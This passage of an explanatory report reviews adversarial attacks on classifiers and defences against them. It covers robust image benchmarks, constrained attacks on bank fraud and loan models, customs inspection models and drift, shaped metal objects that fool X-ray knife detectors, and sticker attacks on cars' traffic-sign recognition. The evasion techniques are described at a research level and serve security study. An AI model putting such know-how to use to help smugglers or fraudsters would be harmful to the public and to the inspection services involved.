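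Transfer weakens the protection that secrecy gives a classifier. A bank can hide its classifier's internals, but an attacker with similar data may be able to build a substitute and develop an attack on it that also fools the bank's classifier. Secrecy still gives some protection, because the attacker needs suitable data and some attempts will fail. Laboratory results on transfer between similar networks also don't establish whether attacks would transfer to the classifier in a commercial car.

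### Training on attacked inputs

The obvious remedy is to include attacks in the training. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make its average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case loss small instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest loss(θ, *x*′, *y*) over all allowed versions *x*′ of *x* ]

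In practice, the software repeats two steps. It first searches for the change to each training image, within the allowed limit, that most increases the current network's loss. It then adjusts the network to do better on the altered images. Because the network keeps changing, the search has to start over each time, so the training takes a lot of computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits, with a single-step search. It reduced the error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as expected from the linear calculation. Adversarial training even slightly reduced the error rate on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

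Attacks built on the original, undefended network fooled the new network 19.6% of the time, which suggests that the 17.9% for attacks built on the new network itself was too optimistic. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the direct attack evidently missed some of the network's weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues later replaced the single step with a search of many steps, and their version became the usual starting point for robust image classifiers.

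Adversarial training does not guarantee anything about a particular input, because the search for harmful changes during training may miss the worst one, and good results on training images may not carry over to new ones. Its benefits can also be narrow. Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a copy of a benchmark's user guide from about 2022, compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with three adversarially trained ones on photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier got 74.4% right and the others between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the loss of accuracy in fog would matter to an operator of road cameras.

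### Proving a bound with noise

Randomised smoothing does offer a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the method its standard form in 2019. The software makes many copies of an input, adds independent random noise to every value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. If *p* is above one half, the majority answer provably stays the same for every change to the input whose total size is below

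*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 97.7% becomes 2.

The linear example shows why noise can support a proof even though noise tests are bad at detecting attacks. Suppose we add noise with σ = 0.25, 25 times as strong as before, to the image whose score is 0.5 above the threshold. The score now varies with a standard deviation of 0.25, so about 2.3% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold. That makes *p* 97.7% and *R* 0.5. An opponent who spreads a total change of 0.5 evenly over 10,000 pixels can move each by 0.005, which lowers the score by exactly 0.5. The error rate under strong noise therefore measures the distance to the threshold. The mistake in a naive noise test is to treat a low error rate under weak noise as a low chance of a successful attack.

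The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original classifier. The software estimates *p* from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. It applies only within the radius *R*, and the guaranteed answer may be wrong, as with the certificates that Cullen and colleagues criticised. Stronger noise can extend the radius but makes the images harder to classify.

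The radius can also be small in practice. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a total change of 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each value by a third of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by four steps, a common limit in robustness tests, would require a radius about twelve times as large.

### Where image robustness stands in 2026

RobustBench ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and aims to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each classifier. According to the 2022 guide, it excludes randomised defences and some other designs because these often only make the standard attacks harder to run.

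*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. For each of RobustBench's four tracks, the table gives the most robust model, the best ordinary model, and how far the ten most robust models trail that ordinary model on average. Clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Images and allowed change | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy | Average gap for the ten most robust |
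|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps of 255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps of 255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps of 255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 13.1 points |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. An ordinary network typically has a robust accuracy of about zero in such tests, so adversarial training has helped a lot. But on the easiest of these datasets, the leading model still fails on a quarter of the images under changes of about 3% of the brightness range.

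Progress has been slow. The 2022 guide lists a leader from March 2021 on the first track, with a robust accuracy of 66.6%. The current leader, from 2024, scores about nine points higher, and RobustBench had no newer models when Bunzel made the comparison. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

The gaps in the table overstate how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a better design or more training data. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same design, where a published figure existed, and found an average gap of between 4.0 and 14.0 points, depending on the track. That comparison includes weaker robust models as well as the leaders, and the published accuracies come from different training set-ups, but it gives a better estimate of the reduction.

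A few percentage points can matter a great deal when the base rate is low. Among the million customs declarations in the example, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate would add almost 10,000 false alarms. An organisation might reasonably accept that if attacks are common and expensive, but not if they are rare.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed an example to prove that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable. In a version with round numbers, each case has one strong signal, +1 or −1, that matches the correct label 95% of the time. Each case also has 10,000 weak signals that are almost pure noise, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1.

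A classifier that averages the weak signals is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels out. But an opponent who can shift every input by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong signal is immune to such small shifts but is right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on data like this, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

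Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that a classifier of real images could in principle be both accurate and robust. In standard datasets, they found that the distance between images of different classes was more than twice the size of the changes attackers are usually allowed in tests, which leaves room for a boundary that no allowed change can cross. On this view, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods.

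The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because distances between the images in a dataset do not show how close the classes come to each other among all the images that could occur. In the constructed example, two cases drawn at random also lie far apart, because each of their 10,000 weak signals contains so much independent noise. The example would pass the same distance test, even though no classifier for it can be both accurate and robust.

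Human vision is a better reason to think that the trade-off is avoidable for photographs. People supply the labels, and the tiny changes that fool networks mostly don't fool people, so human vision is close to being a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The difficulty is finding such a classifier by training. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate, ordinary training finds a fragile one, and adversarial training finds one that is both accurate and robust. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes some constructed problems for which a robust classifier exists and enough data would identify it, yet no method from a broad family that learns from averages over the data can find it efficiently. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs is a problem of this kind.

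So for photographs the trade-off is probably avoidable in principle, though nobody has yet avoided it on the harder benchmarks. The argument from human vision doesn't apply to customs declarations. A smuggler can submit a declaration identical to an honest trader's, and no classifier that sees only the declaration can be right about both. Better training can't fix that, but it can be fixed with more information, such as an X-ray image or the trader's history.

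### Robust classifiers still don't see as people do

If adversarial training made classifiers use the same features as people, one might expect it to help with unfamiliar images too. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four highly robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people then chose between the two answers, and ten people judged each picture.

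On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The four classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%, because every choice a person made agreed with one of two classifiers and contradicted the other. One classifier could still have matched people well at the expense of the rest, but none did. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to create the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

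These results are consistent with the robustness scores, because adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of the training images, and these pictures were farther away. Among the 17 classifiers, the researchers found no sign that those with higher robust accuracy agreed more with people. A high score on RobustBench is therefore little reason to expect sensible answers about a bag packed in a way unlike any in the classifier's training data.

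## Can fraudsters defeat models that read declarations and transactions?

In laboratory tests, fraudsters can defeat these models if the models rely on fields that fraudsters control. Banks and customs services mostly classify tables of data rather than images. Each row is a payment, a loan application or a customs declaration, and each column is a field such as the amount or the country of origin. Customs services are also vulnerable because they seldom find out what their models missed.

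### An attack must also be a valid record

Any pixel in a photograph can become slightly brighter, and the result is still a photograph. The fields of a financial record are less free. A borrower chooses the loan amount and states an income, but can't edit the credit bureau's file or the bank's internal risk score. A card is either a Visa or a Mastercard, although the numbers that a neural network takes as input could describe one that is nine tenths Visa. Other fields depend on each other by arithmetic. For a loan of *L* at a monthly interest rate *r* over *t* months:

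monthly instalment = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 without changing the instalment, the record becomes inconsistent, because the instalment should now be $315.54. The lender's software can reject such a record before the classifier scores it.

In the notation used earlier, *S*(*x*) contains only records that obey every rule and leave the fixed fields unchanged. Fraudsters may also have only indirect control over the other fields. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda by Booking.com staff, points out that fraudsters don't set a model's inputs directly, because the company computes them from what the fraudsters do on its website.

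### The same model under three tests

To find out how much these rules matter, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested the same models with and without them. They used four public datasets and three model families: a small neural network, XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees and is common in banks), and an ensemble that averages the outputs of those two and a simpler statistical model. Their main attack is white-box, and it may change each numerical field by up to a tenth of that field's standard deviation. They ran it against the neural network in three ways:

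1. In the unconstrained test, the attack changes any field and ignores the rules.
2. In the filtered test, the researchers run the same attack and then discard every altered record that breaks a rule.
3. In the built-in test, the software repairs the record after each step of the attack, for instance by recalculating the instalment. A stricter version also freezes the fields that a real applicant couldn't change.

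The table gives the number of successes, meaning valid altered records that changed the model's answer, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Records | Base rate | Filtered afterwards | Rules built in | Rules built in, fixed fields frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans (defaults) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
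| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Anonymised card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

On the loan data, the number of valid altered records that changed the model's answer rose from 3.7 to 2,832.3, although the model and the limit on changes stayed the same. The unconstrained attack had also changed thousands of answers, but only about one in a thousand of those altered records was valid, because it changes each field separately and the instalment then almost never matches the formula. The filtered test therefore mostly measures the attack's failure to follow such rules. A real borrower would obey the instalment rule without trying, because the lender's website normally calculates the instalment.

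Zeng and colleagues also measured how well the model ranks bad cases above good ones, using a score that is roughly the average precision over all detection rates. It runs from 0 to 1, and a random ranking scores about the base rate. On the loans, the network scored 0.308 without an attack and 0.306 in the filtered test, so from those two figures alone the attack would seem to have failed. With the rules built in, the network scored 0.105. That is worse than random and close to the lowest possible value at a base rate of 20%, so nearly every defaulter must have ranked below nearly every reliable borrower. However, the network was weak even without an attack, since 0.308 is not far above the 0.20 expected from a random ranking.

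For the online payments, building in the rules raised the number of successful attacks from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the fixed fields cut it to 4.3, and the ranking score was 0.412, compared with 0.433 without an attack. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network relied mostly on fields that the payer can't change to detect fraud. On the loans, it relied heavily on fields that the borrower fills in. A bank designing a model can therefore check who controls the fields the model relies on most.

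On the loans, the attack changed about 2,830 answers with or without frozen fields. Freezing produced more successes because without it only 73% of the altered records were valid. Freezing probably stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair step didn't cover, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

The choice of test can also change which model looks best. Under a black-box attack on the online payments, XGBoost ranked last of the three model families in the unconstrained test, scoring 0.037, and first in the filtered test, scoring 0.548. Neither result is strong evidence about real fraud, and Zeng and colleagues did not run the built-in test on XGBoost because their main attack doesn't work on decision trees. The kind of model that banks use most therefore has no result under the most realistic test. A model can also score well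 under one attack and badly under another. On the anonymised card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under the same black-box attack and 0.002 under a different one.

### Which defences helped

Adversarial training helped the neural network on all three datasets that have rules. In the strictest test, it raised the ranking score from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online payments, and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments. These gains are probably optimistic because training and testing used the same attack with the same limit on changes. An adaptive attack might be more effective.

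A simpler defence, which pulls extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average, had no effect on the loan results and worsened the results on both payment datasets. This is unsurprising because the attack makes small changes that rarely produce an extreme value. The ensemble had the best score on the anonymised card payments (0.794) but scored only 0.030 on the online payments. The 0.794 figure is very uncertain because each test sample of anonymised payments contained only about ten frauds.

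The success counts could overstate or understate the threat from fraudsters. They include every changed answer, even when the model starts to reject an honest customer, which doesn't help a fraudster. But a limit of a tenth of a standard deviation, an idea borrowed from image research, is too strict for fraud. On the two payment datasets with built-in rules, it even prevents the attack from switching categories, because the repair step keeps the category with the largest value and a change of 0.1 can't turn a 0 into the largest value. A real fraudster can buy a different kind of product. Zeng and colleagues call their limit a stress test and propose that future tests include the attacker's costs and profits.

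### Tests on a bank's data

An older benchmark, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024), covers more neural networks. It evaluated more than 200 models on five tasks in finance, healthcare and security, using an attack with the rules built in. Simonetto's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (2024), reports the results mostly as robust detection rates.

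One of the five tasks uses the same Lending Club data as FraudBench. Without an attack, five network designs detected between 66% and 70% of the loans that a lender should reject. Under attack, four of them detected less than 8%, and the fifth, STG, which learns which fields to ignore, detected 53.6%. Adversarial training raised two of those four above 60%. It also made two others much worse, including STG, which afterwards detected only 15.6% even without an attack. Adding synthetic records to the training produced much higher detection rates, in one case 100%. But a network that rejected every applicant would also score 100% on this measure, so a lender should check precision before trusting such a figure.

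Both benchmarks suggest that testing with invalid records gives misleading results. For ordinarily trained networks, Simonetto found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignored the rules for valid records and robustness to attacks that obeyed them. The main difference between the benchmarks is that TabularBench compares many network designs and defences, while FraudBench includes decision trees and measures the effect of the rules separately from the effect of what an attacker controls.

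Simonetto then repeated the tests on 1,093,587 labelled records from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg that uses machine learning to hold suspicious transactions for manual inspection. The attack reduced one network's detection rate from 73.9% to 8.1% and another's from 78.3% to 26.2%, but it reduced STG's only from 73.4% to 73.0%. Adversarial training raised one network's robust detection rate from 43.3% to 75.5% with almost no loss of ordinary performance, but lowered another's from 8.1% to 1.2%. A defence that works on public data may therefore fail on a bank's own data or with a different network design.

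Accuracy was also a poor guide to detection in the bank's data. Two versions of STG had accuracies of 66.2% and 66.3%, but the first detected 74.6% of the transactions it should have rejected and the second only 11.5%.

None of these networks was the bank's production classifier, which is a random forest, another method that combines decision trees. Public datasets resemble production systems even less. One of FraudBench's four is a simulation, one has fields so anonymised that nobody can write rules for them, and one concerns borrowers who default, most of whom are not fraudsters. In the two sets of real payments, undiscovered fraud counts as legitimate. All four datasets leave out the defences around a classifier, such as limits on repeated attempts or a call to the customer. A bank with good defences of this kind may be safer than the benchmarks suggest, but a bank whose model relies on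 what customers type into a form may not be.

### How customs models choose shipments

Importers mostly cheat by undervaluing goods, according to *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023). Many duties are a percentage of the value of the goods, so an importer who owes 20% and declares $6,000 for goods worth $10,000 saves $800. Importers can also misclassify goods. The tariff code, a number of up to ten digits, identifies the type of goods and so determines the rate of duty. An importer can state the value honestly and still pay too little by declaring a code with a lower rate.

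*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model selects declarations for inspection. The model reads each declaration's importer, broker, country, tariff code, quantity, weight, value and taxes. The software adds ratios, such as value per kilogram, and marks importers, brokers, codes and countries with a bad record. The model then estimates the probability of fraud, and often the extra duty an inspection would bring in. Officers inspect the top-ranked declarations, which in most customs offices make up 1% to 5% of the total.

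Some of these fields are harder to falsify than others, as in a loan application. Officers can weigh a container, and the customs service, not the importer, keeps the importer's record. But the importer chooses the declared value and code, and a new importer has no record of past violations.

Singh and colleagues designed their model, GraphFC, for customs services that inspect few declarations and so have few labels. It links declarations that share an importer or a tariff code, and scores each one partly by its neighbours. It learns first from all declarations, labelled or not, and then from the labelled ones. The researchers tested it on data from three countries, training on earlier years with only 5% of the labels and testing on the latest.

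| Country | Declarations | Base rate | Detection rate, earlier model (DATE) | Detection rate, GraphFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,895,222 | 1.2% | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| B | 1,428,397 | 4.1% | 11.5% | 40.5% |
| C | 2,385,367 | 8.2% | 24.9% | 28.2% |

These rates assume that officers inspect the 5% of declarations with the highest scores. Inspecting 5% at random would find about 5% of the fraud, so all the models helped, but most fraud still got through. Singh and colleagues write that GraphFC consistently beats earlier models by a large margin. It did in country B. In country A, the main version did slightly worse than DATE, though one variant reached 15.2%.

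The test was also easier than real use in two ways. The 5% of labels came from randomly selected declarations, whereas a customs service mostly has labels for shipments that already looked suspicious. The researchers also counted only undervaluation as fraud, so their figures don't measure how well the model finds misclassified goods. They didn't try to evade the model.

### Fraud changes faster than the labels arrive

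A model that works today may become less accurate as fraud data changes, which is known as drift. Tax and colleagues distinguish three causes. Fraudsters change their methods until one succeeds, honest customers change their habits, and companies update other models that filter cases earlier. A redesigned website can change the data suddenly, but fraudsters tend to cause gradual drift because they repeat methods that work and drop those that don't, though they sometimes retry an old method to see whether it still fails.

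Simonetto measured drift in the BGL BNP Paribas records, which span 5.6 years. The bank's real model was too sensitive to share, so he built a similar random forest and trained it on the first 400,000 records. He scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the true labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Without retraining, the score started at 0.560, later varied between 0.517 and 0.610, and ended at 0.544. Retraining helped only a little. Retraining twenty times as often added less than 0.01 to the score, compared with about 0.02 from choosing the model's settings carefully at the start.

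Retraining will probably help less than the literature suggests, partly because of delays. At this bank, a label took about 10 days to arrive and a new model took another 28 days to pass its checks, so even a model that had just entered service would have no training data from the previous 38 days. In the meantime, investigators can write rules by hand against a new fraud method, as Tax and colleagues describe, but only once they have noticed the method.

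Customs data also drift. One country that Kim and colleagues studied imported most of a certain commodity from two countries in 2015, but by 2019 a third country had become the dominant source.

### What nobody inspects, the model can't learn

Retraining requires labels, and many cases never get a reliable one. When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, the victim usually complains within days or weeks, but the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Customs officers have the opposite problem. They find out the truth about the shipments they open, but nobody complains about an undervalued shipment they cleared. Banks have much the same problem with money laundering, which rarely has a victim who would report it.

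Fraudsters who find a gap in the model can keep exploiting it even after the model is retrained. Suppose some importers discover a way of declaring goods that gets a low risk score. Officers don't open the shipments, so the fraud is never recorded in the training data, and the retrained model gives similar declarations low scores too. If the customs service treats every cleared shipment as honest, each undetected fraud is even added to the training data as an example of honest trade. Meanwhile, the share of inspected shipments that turn out to be illicit may stay high, so the service would not see the problem in its own statistics.

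Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied the loop mathematically for insurance claims. They proved that an insurer can update a model in the usual way even if it doesn't choose claims at random, as long as its choice depends only on what it has already observed. But some kinds of claim may then never be investigated. In their simulations, an insurer that always investigated the highest-scoring claims could fail to learn the true probabilities of fraud, however many claims it investigated, while one that picked claims at random, with a probability proportional to the score, learned them. Revelas and colleagues have only conjectured the general conditions under which this works.

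Soemers, Brys and colleagues say in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* that standard practice is to check only the most suspicious card transactions. They built a system that also checks some less suspicious ones to learn from them. In tests on real data and against simulated fraudsters who changed their behaviour to avoid detection, they found that it earned more than commonly used models that don't keep learning, especially when patterns in the data drifted.

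### What random inspection brings in, and what it costs

The best evidence from customs comes from African countries where officers used to inspect nearly every shipment, so researchers know the correct label of almost every declaration. They can test a model on several years of past declarations, hiding the labels that a customs service that inspected fewer shipments would not have obtained, and see how the model would have performed.

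Kim and colleagues simulated customs inspections using trade records from three countries, M, N and T. The simulated service soon inspected only 10% of declarations, and it retrained its model every week. In country T, a service that always chose the most suspicious declarations collected 15.6% of the extra duty that a perfect choice of inspections would have brought in. When it chose a tenth of its inspections at random, it collected 56.7%. The random inspections covered 1% of all declarations, so most of the gain must have come from retraining the model on their results. More sophisticated ways of choosing informative declarations added at most one percentage point. In countries M and N, random inspections raised revenue slightly, from 59.6% to 61.5% and from 83.2% to 84.0%.

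*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) found a real cost. The study added a fourth country, C, used a different model, and varied the share of random inspections with the amount of drift and the model's recent results. The table gives revenue in the last six months of each replay, again as a share of the maximum.

| Country | All inspections random | Most suspicious only | Adjustable share at random |
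|---|---|---|---|
| T | 9.8% | 10.9% | 56.5% |
| C | 10.6% | 28.8% | 36.6% |
| N | 8.7% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| M | 1.8% | 96.6% | 88.6% |

In country T, the model that selected only the most suspicious declarations for inspection eventually performed hardly better than chance. It did worst with new importers, collecting 1.1% of the possible revenue, compared with 13.2% for the adjustable system. In countries M and N, where trade patterns were more stable, the service would have lost revenue by inspecting at random.

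A customs service can't easily tell in advance which kind of country it is in. In country C, choosing only the most suspicious declarations worked best until 2018, and inspecting 20% at random worked best after that. A one-year trial in 2017 would have led the service to abandon random inspection just before that became the better strategy. Because the gains and losses are so lopsided, a small random share seems a reasonable default.

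These replays probably understate how much random inspection helps against deliberate evasion. The importers in the data expected officers to inspect almost everything, so they had no reason to learn what a model overlooks. Kim and colleagues warn that importers might work out a model's patterns, but random inspection makes this less useful because any declaration might still be inspected. But the evidence is narrow. The numbers of importers and the base rates suggest that Singh, Kim and Mai and their colleagues largely used the same countries' data.

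Besides reducing revenue, random inspections delay honest traders. At a base rate of 1.6%, as in country M, about 98 of every 100 random inspections find nothing. For a bank, the equivalent is a control group, a small share of payments that it approves whatever their score. Tax and colleagues note that the bank then knowingly lets some fraud through.

Random inspection is also slow to find rare methods. Suppose a service receives 10,000 declarations a week, inspects the 450 most suspicious and picks 50 of the rest at random. If 20 declarations a week involve a new method that the model misses, the service will find one about every ten weeks on average, and a single case may not be enough to change the model. The service still depends heavily on tips and criminal intelligence to find such methods.

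## Do attacks from the laboratory work on baggage scanners and cars?

Some do, but much less reliably than the first laboratory results suggested. When researchers tried to hide road signs from four commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations they tested had no effect. A later study had far more success at making cars report signs that weren't there. Researchers have also fooled software that detects knives in X-ray images of luggage, but apparently not yet the software that airports use.

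### What a physical attack has to survive

An attacker who wants to fool a car or a baggage scanner has to change a physical object, whereas a fraudster can type an altered value straight into an online form. The physical change reaches the classifier only through a camera or an X-ray sensor. A car's camera first captures a road sign from tens of metres away, when the sign covers so few pixels that fine detail disappears. As the car approaches, the sign grows, the viewing angle changes, and sun or shadow may alter its colours. In a suitcase, other objects overlap with the attacker's item, and the bag may lie at any angle in the scanner. The attacker also rarely has a copy of the manufacturer's classifier, so they usually have to develop the attack on a substitute, and it must then work on the real one.

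Early attacks often failed under these conditions. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, recount that minor changes of view could make an adversarial image harmless, which led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks were no threat. Later attacks allow for many views at once. If *t* stands for one way in which the view can change, such as a different angle or a darker sky, the attacker looks for an altered object *x*′ that maximises

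the average of loss(θ, *t*(*x*′), *y*) over all the expected changes *t*

This is the search step of adversarial training, with an added average over viewing conditions. An adversarial object that works well on average may still fail at some distances, which matters a lot for cars.

Attackers also need practice. *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a study of baggage inspection, points out that checkpoint staff won't let someone test a system repeatedly. But anyone can rent a car and try out signs on it in private.

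### Metal objects in a suitcase

X-rays lose intensity as they pass through an object:

*I* = *I*₀ · exp(−μ*x*)

Here *I*₀ is the original intensity, *x* the thickness of the object, and μ a number that depends on its material. Most attacks on cameras use printed colours and textures, which barely show up in such an image, whereas shape, thickness and material are visible. Liu and colleagues therefore designed small metal objects whose shapes confuse a detector, a program that locates and names items in an image. Their software simulated the colours a scanner uses to display metal, adjusted the shapes against a known detector, and chose positions near the prohibited item but not on top of it. The last condition rules out covering a knife with a metal plate, which staff would easily notice.

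They tested two general-purpose detectors (SSD and Faster R-CNN) and two that other researchers had built for X-ray images (DOAM and LIM). The table shows results on OPIXray, a public set of 8,885 images containing five kinds of blade. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the items, names them correctly and raises fewer false alarms.

| Detector | No attack | Plain metal objects added | Specially shaped and placed objects |
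|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 |
| DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 |

Plain metal objects lowered the scores by only 6 to 12 points, so most of the damage came from the choice of shape and position. On HiXray, a larger set of images from airports, the average drop was about 30 points. The attack hardly affected laptop detection, probably because laptops are much bigger than the metal objects.

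Those tests were digital and white-box. For the physical test, Liu and colleagues printed 16 objects in metal, packed them with everyday belongings, and made 80 images with a commercial scanner. They then ran the images through detectors they had not used to design the objects.

| Detector | No attack | Best position | Slightly shifted or turned | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4 | 33.2 | 51.0 | 76.2 |
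| Faster R-CNN | 95.4 | 24.7 | 57.4 | 75.6 |

The attack still worked after printing and scanning, but its effect depended on position. Small shifts, which are likely when someone carries a bag to a checkpoint, reduced the effect by a quarter to a half. With random placement, the scores fell by 15 to 20 points, and some of that drop may be due to the extra clutter rather than the special shapes.

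The score also falls when a detector mistakes a folding knife for a utility knife, although the alarm would still lead staff to open the bag, so it doesn't measure how often items are detected. Liu and colleagues tried a second version of the attack that aimed to make items disappear. It lowered DOAM's score on OPIXray less, to 38.8, but at a strict confidence setting it raised the number of missed items from 1,274 to 1,632. A smuggler would prefer the second version, even though the first appears more damaging by the usual measure.

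Two defences helped. Adding simple coloured patches to the training images doubled DOAM's score under attack, from 23.1 to 46.7, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary images. An SSD detector trained on the specially shaped objects scored 53.5 under attack. Training on ordinary pixel attacks gave only limited protection, mainly because altering pixels is different from adding an object.

### What nobody has tested at the checkpoint

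The abstract of *X-Adv* mentions a commercial X-ray inspection system, but the researchers used only its scanner. The system's detection software was a trade secret, so they ran their own detectors on the images. They also worked with two-dimensional images, whereas many newer scanners, including those in Frankfurt, produce three-dimensional ones. An attack that relies on how objects look from one direction could fail on those scanners, but this would have to be tested.

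Since then, no published study appears to have tried such an attack on a deployed scanner's detection software. Academic work on detectors still uses the same public images. For example, *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) uses OPIXray, HiXray and one other dataset. Unpublished tests may exist, since Liu and colleagues reported their results to two suppliers and an airport checkpoint.

Suppliers' disclosures don't show whether laboratory attacks work on baggage scanners. The Swiss research centre CASRA surveyed ten suppliers for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). Those that gave figures mostly reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, with false-alarm rates of up to 10%. Each supplier had used its own set of items, so the figures aren't comparable. Several said that overlapping objects and awkward angles make detection worse, even when nobody arranges them on purpose. Some planned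 no tests at the airport after installation.

Certification could also delay defences against new attacks. The July list from the European Civil Aviation Conference, ECAC (2026), limits approval of the Smiths Detection scanner to specific versions of the detection algorithm and specific trays. CASRA expected suppliers to need a new certificate whenever they changed their software. This requirement protects airports from careless updates, but it would also prevent a supplier that learned of a new attack from quickly deploying a retrained detector.

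Liu and colleagues argued that a smuggler would still find it hard to get past the human inspectors. That was reasonable in 2023, but the argument is weaker now that airports can use the certified Smiths Detection system for alarm-only viewing, in which people see only the images that the system flags. Even when people look at every image, a misplaced alarm can distract them, according to an experiment with 112 airport screeners in CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025).

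### Hiding signs from four cars

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked for the automotive supplier Harman, reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. They altered speed-limit signs so that people would still read the original limit but a classifier would read a different one. They tested about 1,500 designs on their own classifier and printed a small selection. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h and in changing daylight.

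The 40% figure covers only designs that had already passed a strict selection, so a typical design would do much worse. It also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. An attacker needs only one sign that works, so consistency from lap to lap matters more than the percentage. But the test involved a single car, so it provides little evidence about other makes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised both stop signs and speed limits, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limits, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a classifier, and prepared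 each with two substitute classifiers, making 30 combinations of function, attack and classifier. They drove past each sign three times, and counted an attack as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar classifiers in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
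| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The original papers were a poor guide even to which attack would work best. FTE had the highest published success rate, and its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every combination tested here.

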